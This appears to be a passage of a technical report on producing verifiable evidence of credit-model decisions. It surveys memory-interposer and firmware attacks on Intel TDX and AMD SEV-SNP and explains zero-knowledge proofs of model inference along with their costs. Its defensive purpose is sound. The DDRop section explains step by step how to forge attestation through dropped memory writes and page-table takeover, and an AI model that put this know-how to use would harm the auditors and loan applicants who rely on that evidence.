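The active method behind Battering RAM does not work on DDR5, which has a different command format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does, using $159 in parts, excluding labour and development. The interposer makes the memory module reject selected write commands and hides the error message from the processor, which later reads the old data as if they were new. The researchers disclosed the attack in September and released the board designs, firmware and attack code.

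Encryption does not prevent this because old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. Encryption alone does not provide memory freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory are the latest version written. Suppose the credit program writes a score of 640 and then replaces it with 587 at the same address. If the second write never reaches memory, the program still reads 640, and nothing in the encrypted data shows that the score is out of date.

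On TDX, DDRop takes over page tables, the lists that determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Intel's firmware first fills each new table with empty entries, but DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker left there in advance. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server.

The consequences depend on which of TDX's two integrity modes the server uses. The default, logical integrity, tracks whether data belong to a protected machine but adds no cryptographic check. The attacker can therefore overwrite another protected machine's encrypted settings. The overwritten settings decrypt to random data because that machine has a different key, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning on debug mode. The host can then copy the machine's memory in readable form and restore the original settings. The attestation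 report still shows debug mode as off, so the debug-mode check described earlier would not reveal the attack.

Cryptographic integrity is stronger. The processor uses the virtual machine's key to compute a short message authentication code (MAC), which it stores with the data. Wilke gives the MAC's length as 28 bits, so a random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of going undetected. The MAC prevents the attack on another machine's settings, so some press reports recommend the mode as a defence.

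A MAC check does not prevent a forged measurement, because the lender would target its own virtual machine. The machine's measurement is encrypted with the same key as the rest of its memory, so when the machine overwrites the measurement through the false page table, the processor encrypts the new value with the right key and adds a correct MAC. The old page-table entries also pass the check, because the processor wrote them earlier with that key and a MAC does not show when data was written.

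The lender could thus start a program that signs any score, give it the approved program's measurement and request a genuine report. The supplier's key server would accept the report and release the key to the model's weights. Cryptographic integrity would still be worth turning on to protect the applicant's data from an attacker who rents a machine on the same server, but it would give the examiner almost no additional protection against the lender.

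De Meulemeester and colleagues show that DDRop can make AMD SEV-SNP machines use old data, but they report forged attestation only for Intel TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) likewise presents full control of a protected machine as a TDX result. AMD machines are still not the better choice for a lender's evidence, because Fabricked, Staleus and Mior forged or altered SEV-SNP's evidence without an interposer.

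### When the lender owns the server

Intel and AMD responded to both TEE.fail and DDRop by saying that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for this reason.

There is a reasonable case for this exclusion. A large cloud company guards its data centres, so an outsider who wants to attack one customer has to get past the guards and find the right server. Designing a processor to resist anyone with physical access would also be expensive. Customers who worry mainly about hackers or the host's administrators can benefit from a TEE that stops only software attacks.

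In practice, however, the chip makers exclude only some physical attacks. Memory encryption is partly meant to protect data from people with physical access, such as someone who removes a memory module and reads it. Wilke considers the current designs sufficient against an attacker who gets a single snapshot of the encrypted memory, but not against one who can read or alter it repeatedly. The chip makers also fixed BadRAM, an attack that needed access to the memory modules.

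The exclusion removes most of the protection the examiner needs when a lender runs the credit model in its own building. The lender chooses the servers, employs the technicians and controls the hypervisor and BIOS, so it already has everything DDRop requires except the interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues say installing the interposer takes minutes and only one visit, and the rest of the attack is done in software. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain services, whose operators use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operators, although the hardware's protections depend on the operator being trustworthy.

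Forging a receipt would still be harder than editing a database, because the lender would need skilled staff willing to commit fraud and keep quiet about it. An honest lender's receipts also still help to catch mistakes or a clerk who changes figures. But when the lender itself is under suspicion, receipts from hardware in its own building are only slightly better evidence than a log it signed with its own key.

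Renting machines from a cloud company does not by itself solve the problem, because TEE.fail's forged reports can come from any computer. The lender could buy one Intel server, extract its key, and present forged reports as if they came from the rented machine. The examiner therefore has to know that the chip named in the report was in the cloud company's data centre on the day of the decision.

### Which defences help

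Updates are the main defence against software attacks, and the examiner's staff can check whether they are installed from the version numbers in the attestation report. BadFuse shows that this check can fail on older chips. Updates will not stop TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's statement that microcode cannot change how memory encryption works on existing processors.

The best defence now available against interposers is to deny the lender physical access to the server and to check which server produced the report. Chuang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A verifier can ask for proof that the machine is in a secure data centre, as Proof of Cloud does, or accept reports only from a list of specific chips. For the loan, the cloud company could give the supervisor the chips' identifiers when the lender's model is approved. A key stolen from a chip not on the list would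 then be useless. The list must be updated as the company replaces servers, and it gives no protection if an employee of the cloud company helps the lender.

Inspection can also help, but only to a limited extent. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow down the memory, and operators could look for both signs. DDRop is compact and runs at full speed. Someone who opened the server would probably still notice an extra board under a memory module, so unannounced inspections and sealed cases would raise the risk for a dishonest lender. But the lender could remove the board after extracting a key and keep using the key, so an inspection a year later would probably find nothing. Seals and access records therefore need to cover the whole period in which the machine signs receipts.

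A lasting solution would be to build freshness into the memory encryption. The processor could keep a counter *n* for each small block of memory, raise it with every write, and include it in both calculations:

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *n*, *m*) and *t* = MAC(*k*, *a*, *n*, *c*)

where *t* is the code stored with the data. If an interposer drops a write, the old data have the wrong counter and fail the check. The counter also changes the ciphertext when the data stay the same, so a dictionary like the one in TEE.fail would no longer work.

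The overhead comes from storing and checking the counters. A server with 1 terabyte of memory has about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes. At 8 bytes per counter, the counters take up 128 gigabytes, far more than fits on the processor. They have to be kept in ordinary memory, where the attacker could replace them too. A tree of further codes, with its top inside the processor, must therefore protect them. If each entry covers eight below it, the tree has 12 levels for 1 terabyte and 8 for 512 megabytes. Reading one block can require reading and checking several others first, though a cache can avoid some of this work.

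The original version of SGX protected both the integrity and the freshness of memory. Intel dropped both protections from its server processors when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A conventional credit model fits easily in 512 megabytes, so these protections would be practical for the lender if a chip maker offered them again on servers. A large language model needs far more memory and would incur more overhead. Freshness protection would not stop cache and page leaks, which do not depend on old data, or BadFuse, which takes the root seed from the chip itself.

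The table lists the main attacks. "None" means that the attacker needs no equipment beyond the server.

| Attack | Access | Equipment cost | Broken guarantee | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Host software, AMD | None | Secrecy of keys and control of the virtual machine | Microcode from July and October 2025 |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor, AMD | None | Secrecy of register contents and some memory | Microcode from August 2026, with platform firmware planned for November |
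| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS, AMD | None | Memory isolation and attestation | Firmware from late 2025 and a minimum version in the verifier's policy |
| BadFuse | Host software and firmware, AMD 7003 series | None | Attestation for every firmware version | Reject this series, since a full fix needs new hardware |
| Staleus | Hypervisor, AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | None | Memory isolation and attestation | Follow AMD's advisory |
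| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card, AMD | A graphics card, if the server has none | Memory isolation and attestation | Firmware from August 2026, with platform firmware planned for December |
| BadRAM | Brief access to memory modules | No figure | Attestation on SEV-SNP | Software fixes and a check for duplicate addresses at start-up |
| Battering RAM | Interposer on DDR4, Intel and AMD | Under €50 | Memory isolation | Guarded premises |
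| WireTap | Interposer on DDR4, Intel SGX | No figure | Secrecy of memory | Guarded premises |
| TEE.fail | Interposer on DDR5, Intel and AMD | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of keys, and through them attestation on SGX and TDX | Guarded premises and a list of approved chips |
| DDRop | Interposer on DDR5 and control of the host, Intel and AMD | $159 in parts | Integrity of memory, and on TDX also attestation | Guarded premises now, memory freshness in future processors |

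## Turning a model's computation into a zero-knowledge proof

Hardware evidence is weak when the lender runs the credit model in its own building. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because the examiner does not have to trust the computer that produces it.

To make such a proof, the lender has to turn the model into arithmetic of a particular kind. The work has six steps:

1. The lender replaces the model's fractional numbers by whole numbers and expresses the calculation in a finite field, a number system with exact arithmetic.
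2. It commits to the weights once, when the supervisor approves the model.
3. For each applicant, it runs the model, keeps every intermediate value and commits to these values too.
4. It proves the matrix multiplications by sumcheck and the other functions by lookup arguments.
5. It opens the commitments at a few random points, which ties the proof to the approved weights.
6. It uses a hash function to generate the random questions that an examiner would otherwise have to ask in person, so that she can check the proof a year later.

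### Whole numbers and finite fields

Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each operation. Most proof systems need exact arithmetic, so the lender first quantises the model, replacing each number by an integer and a shared scale. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, a system for proving the output of the small language model GPT-2, use the formula

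*x* = *S*(*q* − *z*)

where *x* is the original number, *q* is the integer, *S* is the scale and *z* is the integer that represents zero. With *S* = 0.01 and *z* = 0, the number 0.37 becomes 37 and 2.4 becomes 240. Their product is 8,880, at a scale of 0.0001. To return to the scale of 0.01, the lender divides by 100 and rounds 88.8 to 89. The result represents 0.89, while the exact product is 0.888.

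These small errors can add up to a slightly different score. An applicant who scores just below the cut-off in the original model might score just above it in the quantised version. The supervisor should therefore approve the quantised model, and the lender should use that model for the decision itself.

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, proposes a protocol for approximate arithmetic in which the verifier accepts sums that are correct within a chosen tolerance. A false claim is likely to fail if its error is large compared with the tolerance, but a small error can pass.

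A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving the set. The simplest kind contains the integers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime number. After each operation, one keeps only the remainder from dividing by *p*. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9 and −1 = 100. Division is also exact, so 7/2 is 54, because 2 × 54 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7.

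The field must be large enough for the model's numbers. Modulo 101, the refused applicant's score of 587 would be indistinguishable from 82. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that systems based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits. Some newer systems use 31 to 64 bits, which computers handle faster.

### Committing to the weights and the witness

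The SHA-256 hash that the lender submitted to the supervisor can only be used to check a complete file of weights. For a zero-knowledge proof, the lender needs a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove one fact about the weights without revealing them.

A polynomial is a formula made of powers of one or more variables, such as 14 + 68*b* + 9*b*². A polynomial can represent any list of numbers. For the list (23, 32), the polynomial 23 + 9*b* gives the first entry at *b* = 0 and the second at *b* = 1. It also has values at other points, such as 113 at *b* = 10. A longer list needs one variable for each binary digit of an entry's position, so 4,096 entries need 12 variables. With a polynomial commitment, the lender fixes the whole polynomial in advance and can later prove its value at any single point, which is called opening the commitment.

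*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), a system for language models of up to 13 billion parameters, uses a commitment scheme called Hyrax. A Hyrax commitment grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a matrix of 16 million weights needs a commitment of only a few thousand elements. In both zkLLM and zkGPT, the lender commits to the weights once and reuses the commitment for every applicant. Someone with access to the weights must still confirm that the commitment belongs to the approved model, which they can do by recomputing it from the weights and the random numbers used to hide them.

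The lender then runs the quantised model on the applicant's file and records the witness, the private values used to compute the score. In zkGPT, these also include every value the lender looked up in a table. The lender must commit to all of them before it learns the random questions, or it could choose false values to suit the questions.

Qu and colleagues treat the model's input as public, so anyone who checks the proof would see the loan applicant's figures. The lender should instead publish only a commitment to those figures.

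### Checking a matrix product

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Suppose one layer of the credit model has a weight matrix *W* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the applicant's figures are *x* = (5, 6). All calculations are modulo 101. The layer's output is

*y* = *Wx* = (1·5 + 2·6, 3·5 + 4·6) = (17, 39).

The examiner could repeat this calculation, but she would need the secret weights and would have to do as much work as the lender. She can instead check a random combination of the outputs. She picks *r* = (2, 7), and if *y* is correct, *r*·*y* must equal (*rW*)·*x*:

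- *r*·*y* = 2·17 + 7·39 = 307 = 4
- *rW* = (2·1 + 7·3, 2·2 + 7·4) = (23, 32)
- (*rW*)·*x* = 23·5 + 32·6 = 307 = 4

If the lender falsely claims that *y* = (17, 40), then *r*·*y* = 314 = 11 (mod 101), which does not match. Because the examiner picks *r* at random, a false *y* passes this check with probability 1/101.

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, but checking the result with a random combination takes only a few million. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses the same idea in ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. ZK-DeepSeek uses powers of one random number as the entries of *r*.

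The examiner still cannot compute *rW*, because she does not have the weights. Sumcheck solves this problem by reducing the whole sum to a claim about one random point. The lender writes the two lists (23, 32) and (5, 6) as polynomials:

*A*(*b*) = 23 + 9*b* and *X*(*b*) = 5 + *b*.

The claim is now that *A*(0)*X*(0) + *A*(1)*X*(1) = 4. The two parties proceed as follows:

1. The lender multiplies the polynomials and sends the examiner the result, *g*(*b*) = 14 + 68*b* + 9*b*². (The constant is 23·5 = 115, which is 14 modulo 101.)
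2. The examiner checks that *g* contains no power above *b*² and that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 14 + 91 = 105 = 4.
3. She picks a random challenge, *b* = 10, and computes *g*(10) = 1,594 = 79.
4. She checks that *A*(10)·*X*(10) is also 79. She gets *X*(10) = 15 from the applicant's figures. The lender opens its commitment to the weights to prove that *A*(10) = 113 = 12. Since 12·15 = 180 = 79, the check succeeds.

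The lender can prove *A*(10) from the commitment because *A*(10) is a linear combination of the four weights: −18·1 + 20·2 − 63·3 + 70·4 = 113. The multipliers −18, 20, −63 and 70 depend only on *r* and *b*, so the examiner can compute them herself.

Now suppose the lender claims *y* = (17, 40). It has to show that the sum is 11, but the true *g* gives 4, so it must send a different polynomial. It might choose 21 + 7*b* + 63*b*². At *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 this polynomial gives 21 and 91, which add to 112 = 11, so it passes step 2. But at *b* = 10 it gives 28, not 79, so the examiner rejects the proof.

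The lender would have escaped detection if she had picked *b* = 1 or *b* = 2, where the false polynomial has the same value as the true one. Any false quadratic matches the true one at no more than two points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2. The lender's chance of escaping detection in this check is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%.

A 2% chance is far too high for evidence about a loan, but it shrinks as the field grows. Longer lists have more variables, and sumcheck handles one variable per round. The lender sends a polynomial in that variable, the examiner fixes the variable at a random value, and the number of terms in the sum halves. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the general limit on a false claim's chance of passing:

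*m* · *d* / |*F*|

where *m* is the number of variables, *d* is the highest power of any one variable and |*F*| is the number of elements in the field. For a list of 4,096 numbers, *m* is 12 and *d* is 2. In a field with about 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance is then at most 24/2¹²⁸, or about 7 in 10³⁸. Systems that calculate with 31-bit numbers can reach the same level of security by taking their random challenges from a larger field built on the small one.

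Qu and colleagues found a way to reduce the lender's work in this step. To evaluate the polynomials, the lender normally has to multiply each weight by a random field element, which is slow. Quantised weights take only a limited number of values, so the lender can calculate the possible products in advance and then just add them up. For a GPT-2 matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, they estimate that this takes 4.5 million additions. The usual method needs 8.4 million multiplications and 4.2 million additions. If a multiplication takes as long as five additions, their method is about ten times faster.

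### Rounding and activation functions

Field arithmetic has no direct way to round a number, compare two numbers or compute an exponential. In Qu and colleagues' method, the lender supplies the result of each of these operations and proves that it is correct, instead of simulating the operation step by step.

For the earlier rounding of 88.8 to 89, the proof has to show that 88.8 is at least 88.5 and less than 89.5. Multiplying everything by 200 removes the fractions:

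17,700 ≤ 17,760 < 17,900.

The middle number is 60 above the lowest permitted value and 139 below the highest, 17,899. If both differences appear in a table of the numbers from 0 to 199, the rounding is correct. Division and square roots each need one such range check.

A lookup argument proves that the lender's values appear in an agreed table without revealing which entries it used. The same method works for activation functions, which a network applies to the results of each matrix product. The most common simple one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. A tiny table for it looks like this:

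| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the model applied ReLU to −1, 2, 2 and 0. The lender must show that the pairs (−1, 0), (2, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 0) are all in the table. In Sun and colleagues' method, the examiner first picks a random number α, and both sides merge each pair into one number, input + α · output. With α = 10 and arithmetic modulo 101, the table becomes 99, 100, 0, 11 and 22, and the lender's pairs become 100, 22, 22 and 0.

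The lender counts how often it used each table entry, which gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, and commits to these counts. The examiner then picks another random number, β, and checks that

sum of 1/(β + *s*) = sum of *m*/(β + *t*)

where *s* runs over the lender's merged pairs, *t* runs over the table entries and *m* is the count for each entry. With β = 3, both sides equal 1/2 + 1/25 + 1/25 + 1/3, which is 77 modulo 101. If the lender replaces the pair (−1, 0) by the false pair (−1, 1), the left side changes to 85 and the right side stays at 77. The lender cannot adjust the counts to hide this, because it committed to them before it knew β. In a real proof the counts and the merged pairs are secret, so the lender proves the two sums by sumcheck.

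A full table would be too large for many functions, since a 32-bit input needs more than 4 billion entries. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting each input into pieces of 5 to 12 bits and using a small table for each piece. For a ReLU that also rounds its input, Sun and colleagues use one table for the rounded value and another for the remainder. If each table has 65,536 entries, the two together have about 131,000, while a single table of all combinations would have 4.3 billion.

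Choosing a simpler activation function may not make proving much easier. In the preprint *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML*, Jo (2026) examines one type of lookup argument and finds that the work per lookup depends on which table entries the model uses but not on their values. With this type of argument, a smooth curve and a simple step function require the same work per lookup.

Language models also use softmax, which turns a row of numbers *z* into positive numbers that add up to 1:

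output *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over the row).

Each output depends on the whole row, so a table would need an entry for every possible row. Sun and colleagues subtract a constant from every number in the row, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1 without any division. The lender supplies this constant without proving how it was found. The examiner checks only that the outputs add up to 1, within a small tolerance for rounding, since a wrong constant would give a different total.

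The lender can split exponentials by digits. For example, exp(−37) = exp(−30) × exp(−7), so a table for the tens and another for the units can replace one large table. In zkGPT, the lender instead uses a single table of exponentials and proves the division with a range check.

These methods change the model's results slightly. *NanoZK* (2026) uses 16-bit tables for softmax and other functions, and reports that the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, changed by less than 0.0001. Qu and colleagues combine neighbouring calculations so that the lender rounds once instead of twice. This removes nearly 30% of the rounding checks in the attention layers and never increases the rounding error. It also saves time, because range checks were the slowest part of their system.

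### Chaining the layers

The example covered one layer, but a network has many, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. One solution is to prove each layer separately and link the proofs. In *NanoZK*, the lender commits to the values passed between layers, and the examiner checks that each layer starts from the values the previous one produced.

The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, works backwards from the output instead. In the example, the examiner ended with two claims, *A*(10) = 12 and *X*(10) = 15. She could check *X*(10) because *x* contained the applicant's figures. If *x* had been the output of an earlier layer, she could not have checked it this way, so the lender would have run sumcheck on that layer to prove that *X*(10) = 15. That would leave a new claim about the layer before it. They repeat this until the only remaining claims are about the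 weights and the applicant's figures, which the lender proves by opening its commitments.

In the original GKR, each layer can use values only from the layer directly before it, so the weights would have to pass unchanged through every earlier layer, which adds a lot of unnecessary work. Qu and colleagues use a modified version in which any layer can also read directly from the input layer, where the weights are stored. Checking each layer then produces claims about the input layer, and a final sumcheck merges them into one.

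They also store the rounded intermediate results in the input layer. The proof for the tenth layer can then start from stored values without waiting for the ninth, so the lender can process many layers at once. The proof must still show that every stored value follows correctly from the others, or the lender could insert a false result halfway through the network.

### Making a proof that an examiner can check later

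So far, the examiner has picked *r*, *b*, α and β herself. In the loan case, she arrives a year after the decision and might not be the only person who needs to check it. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for her to take part. Whenever the protocol needs a random number, the lender hashes everything it has produced up to that point and uses the result:

challenge = H(public statement ‖ all earlier messages).

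The lender cannot choose a convenient challenge, because changing any earlier message changes the hash unpredictably. A year later, the examiner recomputes each hash and runs the same checks as before. The software has to include every earlier message in the hash, since omitting one can let a false proof pass.

The transform also makes a large field more important. A lender facing a live examiner gets only one attempt to cheat, but a lender working alone can change a random number in its commitment and try again as often as it likes. With a 2% chance per attempt, it would succeed after about 50 attempts on average, while a chance of 7 in 10³⁸ would require more than 10³⁷ attempts, which isn't feasible.

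The Fiat–Shamir transform works only for protocols in which the verifier's messages are random numbers that she does not need to keep secret. Sumcheck meets this condition, but some other systems do not. Qu and colleagues note that systems based on a technique called VOLE need a live verifier and gigabytes of communication. Those systems would not suit an examiner who checks the proof later. A zkGPT proof, by comparison, is 101 kilobytes. Xia and colleagues describe the zkLLM software they tested as interactive, so a lender that wanted to store its proofs would have to add the transform first.

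Sumcheck on its own does not keep the weights secret either. In the example, the examiner knows *X*(*b*) and receives *g*(*b*). She can divide *g*(*b*) by *X*(*b*) to get *A*(*b*) = 23 + 9*b*, which gives her *rW* = (23, 32). A second proof with a different *r* would usually let her work out all four weights. To prevent this, the lender commits to a random polynomial and mixes it into the ones it sends. Qu and colleagues say this masking can be added to their protocol, so a lender with a secret model should check that its software includes it.

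### Comparing the main kinds of proof

Some proof systems need a trusted setup, in which organisers generate public values from a secret random number. They must then destroy the number, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. Usually many people contribute to the setup, and it is safe if at least one of them destroys their share.

Groth16, an older system with very short proofs, needs a separate setup for each circuit (the model written as additions and multiplications). The lender would have to organise another setup if it changed the structure of its model. Plonk and its successors need only one setup for all circuits up to a certain size.

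The systems also differ in their resistance to quantum computers. Many commitments rely on a problem about elliptic curves that ordinary computers cannot solve in practice, but a large quantum computer could. Hash functions are much harder for quantum computers to attack.

| Kind of proof | Setup | Proof size | Resistance to quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck and GKR with elliptic-curve commitments, as in zkLLM | None with Hyrax, one reusable trusted setup with KZG (another commitment scheme) | Under 200 KB for zkLLM | No, since a quantum computer could forge proofs |
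| Plonk-style, as in ZK-DeepSeek | One reusable trusted setup with KZG | With KZG, the same for any size of model | No, with elliptic-curve commitments |
| Hash-based | No trusted setup | Larger, often several megabytes | Probably |

These categories overlap because the commitment is largely a separate choice. Xia and colleagues ran a GKR prover on the same transformer block (one of the repeated units of a language model) with different commitments. The proof was 0.90 to 0.96 megabytes with elliptic-curve commitments and 6.56 megabytes with a hash-based one. The hash-based version also used a smaller field, so the commitment may not account for the whole difference. They found no publicly available hash-based system that could prove a complete large language model.

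In ZK-DeepSeek, Wang uses recursion to keep the proof short. The lender splits the model into small pieces and proves each one. It then makes a proof that two of these proofs are valid, and repeats this until a single proof covers the whole model. Wang says the system needs no trusted setup, but also that it uses a universal and updatable reference string, which a trusted setup normally produces. A lender would have to clear up this discrepancy before relying on the system.

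An outside timestamp limits the risk from quantum computers, as it does with stolen chip keys, because a proof forged in 2040 could not have a genuine timestamp from 2026. A timestamp based on elliptic curves would itself need to be renewed before quantum computers could forge it.

### Proving a whole written answer

A conventional credit model produces its score in one run, so one proof covers the decision. A language model that writes an assessment of the applicant's file needs many runs, or forward passes, because each one produces only the next token, based on the text so far. If the lender proves only the last pass, it can invent all the text before it.

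Proving each pass separately would repeat a lot of work, because each pass starts again from the beginning of the file. For a file of 1,024 tokens and an assessment of 256, the passes would process almost 295,000 tokens in total. In normal use, the model avoids this by keeping earlier results in memory. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) states that a proof that follows this process needs either a circuit that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally heavy simulation of computer memory.

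DeepProve avoids both by proving the finished text. This works because of the causal mask, a rule in these models that each token can depend only on the tokens before it. If the lender feeds the file and the complete assessment into the model together, the model predicts the next token at every position in a single pass, and these predictions are the same as those it made while writing. The proof then only has to show that each token in the assessment is the one the model would have produced at that point. In the example, the pass covers about 1,280 tokens instead of 295,000.

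If the lender's software always picks the most likely token, the examiner can check this directly. Many services pick randomly among likely tokens to vary their answers. The proof must then also fix the random numbers, or the lender could generate many assessments and claim that the harshest came up by chance.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) use the causal mask in the same way in *zkAgent*. They also found that the quantisation has to be independent of the input. Many systems set the scale *S* from the largest number they encounter. A longer text can change that number, and therefore the rounding of earlier results, so a pass over the complete text might not match the passes that produced it. In zkAgent, the scales depend only on the weights, which also ensures that an honest lender can always produce a valid proof, whatever the applicant's file contains.

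The four main systems for language models therefore prove different statements:

| System | One proof covers | Models in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One forward pass | Up to 13 billion parameters |
| zkGPT | One forward pass | GPT-2 |
| DeepProve | All the tokens of an answer | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) |
| zkAgent | A whole session, including the use of tools | GPT-2 |

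Gailly and colleagues, most of whom work for the proof company Lagrange Labs, consider the earlier systems incomplete. They call zkGPT a partial implementation for a single token and argue that zkLLM covers only specific components, but Sun and colleagues present zkLLM as a proof of the entire inference process. Part of the disagreement is about where inference begins and ends. Qu and colleagues' proof starts from an embedding matrix, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, so the examiner would need another way to confirm that these numbers represent the applicant's file. zkAgent's proof also covers the conversion from text to numbers and the choice of each output token.

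An AI agent's decision is harder to prove because the agent can use outside tools. When assessing the loan, it might request the applicant's record from a credit bureau and use a calculator to compare his debts with his income. A proof about the model alone would include the tools' answers as input without verifying them, so the lender could invent a missed payment and still produce a valid proof.

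In zkAgent, each tool's answer needs its own proof, which becomes part of the proof for the whole session. For a program such as the calculator, the lender can use a zkVM, software that proves an ordinary program ran correctly. For the credit bureau, it can use zkTLS, which proves that certain data came from a particular server over an encrypted connection. A recording of the connection would not be enough, because both ends of a TLS connection share the same encryption keys and the lender could forge the bureau's reply.

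For this purpose, *VET Your Agent* (2025) uses notarised recordings, in which an outside party vouches for the exchange. The examiner has to trust that this party did not collude with the lender, but the bureau does not need to change its systems, as it would to sign credit reports.

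## What proving costs in time, memory and money

A lender has to do far more work to prove a score than to compute it. The proof still takes less than a second on a desktop computer for a small credit model, but it takes many minutes on a GPU for a language model with billions of parameters.

Xia and colleagues give several reasons for the extra work. Chip makers design GPUs to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so each product of two 256-bit numbers in a proof takes many smaller multiplications. The witness can also be much larger than the model. To prove one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for a 7-billion-parameter model, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fits on one GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. Committing to these data is also slow. One hash-based scheme takes 463 seconds on a high-end server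 processor to commit to a polynomial with 268 million coefficients and prove its value.

### Published proving times

Scaramuzza and colleagues measured the small models below with ezkl and snarkjs, two software packages for making proofs. Each system's own developers reported the proving times for the language models. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Model | Hardware | What was proved | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
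|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snarkjs | Logistic regression, 110 parameters | Apple M4 Pro | One score | 0.41 seconds | 20.7 KB | 0.33 seconds |
| ezkl | Logistic regression, 110 parameters | Apple M4 Pro | One score | 0.61 seconds | 33.2 KB | 0.16 seconds |
| ezkl | Credit network, 7,800 parameters | Apple M4 Pro | One score | 0.74 seconds | 20.8 KB | 0.15 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | One forward pass, probably over 32 tokens | 21.8 seconds | 101 KB | – |
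| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | All tokens of an answer | 174 tokens per minute | – | 1–3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | All tokens of an answer | 86 tokens per minute | 12.7–18.1 MB in tests by Xia and colleagues | 1–3.7 seconds |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | A session of 512 tokens | 0.40 seconds per token, or 205 seconds | – | 0.42 seconds |
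| zkLLM | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | One forward pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Under 200 KB | – |

These rows are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in hardware, text length, rounding, level of security and what they prove. Dividing zkGPT's 21.8 seconds by its 32 input tokens gives 0.68 seconds per token, about twice DeepProve's 0.34. But a forward pass produces only one new token, so zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds or more for each token of a written answer.

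DeepProve's rates are the best its developers obtained on two machines. Gailly and colleagues also report 1,855 tokens per minute when they spread the work over several computers. Spreading the work shortens the wait and reduces the memory each computer needs, but the lender has to pay for all the computers.

Xia and colleagues repeated one of DeepProve's published tests, using Gemma 3 and 512 tokens on 24 processor threads. They measured 57.1 tokens per minute, close to the published 64. However, this rate appears to leave out the time DeepProve needs to run the quantised model and record the witness, which took 67% of the 1,615 seconds in their test. With that time included, DeepProve handled only about 19 tokens per minute.

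Other published figures are even harder to use. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of such claims by the IT company noze, the preprint for one system reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single processor core but doesn't describe the test. NanoZK's figure of 68 seconds for a transformer block as wide as GPT-2's is a projection, as its developers timed complete blocks only up to a sixth of that width. Extrapolating is risky because proving the attention part took 0.9 seconds at a width of 16 and 184 seconds at 256, about 200 times as long for 16 times the width.

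### Proofs for small credit models

Of the models in the table, the credit network is closest to the lender's. Scaramuzza and colleagues trained it on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, with 24 input values per applicant. The proof took an average of 739 milliseconds over ten runs. Their auditing software added roughly half a second for tasks such as starting programs and passing files between them.

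At that speed, the lender would need about 12 minutes to prove a thousand applications, or 21 minutes with the extra half-second for each. The proofs would together take up 21 megabytes, and the examiner could check each one in about 0.15 seconds.

For logistic regression, a simple formula that weights and adds the applicant's figures, snarkjs (which uses Groth16) produced a smaller proof in less time than ezkl, but ezkl's proof was quicker to check. These differences are too small to matter for loans. It matters more that Groth16 needs a separate trusted setup for each circuit.

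Proving time can rise in jumps as a model gains parameters. The ezkl software pads every circuit until its number of rows is a power of two, 2^*K*, and the main operation takes time proportional to that number. Most of the proving time therefore stays the same until the circuit outgrows its padded size, when it roughly doubles.

Scaramuzza and colleagues saw this with five versions of an image-recognition model. The versions had between 0.4 and 3.5 million parameters, but all took between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds to prove. This result needs confirmation because each version was tested only once, and it is surprising that the largest fits in the same number of rows as the smallest when it does about 30 times as many multiplications. Many lenders use large sets of decision trees. These need a different circuit, so their proving times could differ a lot from those of a neural network.

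### Where the time goes in larger proofs

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues published measurements of six proof systems with public code. They divided each system's proving time into eight categories, including building the witness, sumcheck, lookups, committing and opening. They usually did one warm-up run and three timed runs, though a few long tests ran only once. Because the systems use different models and security levels, the researchers compared shares of proving time rather than ranking the systems by speed.

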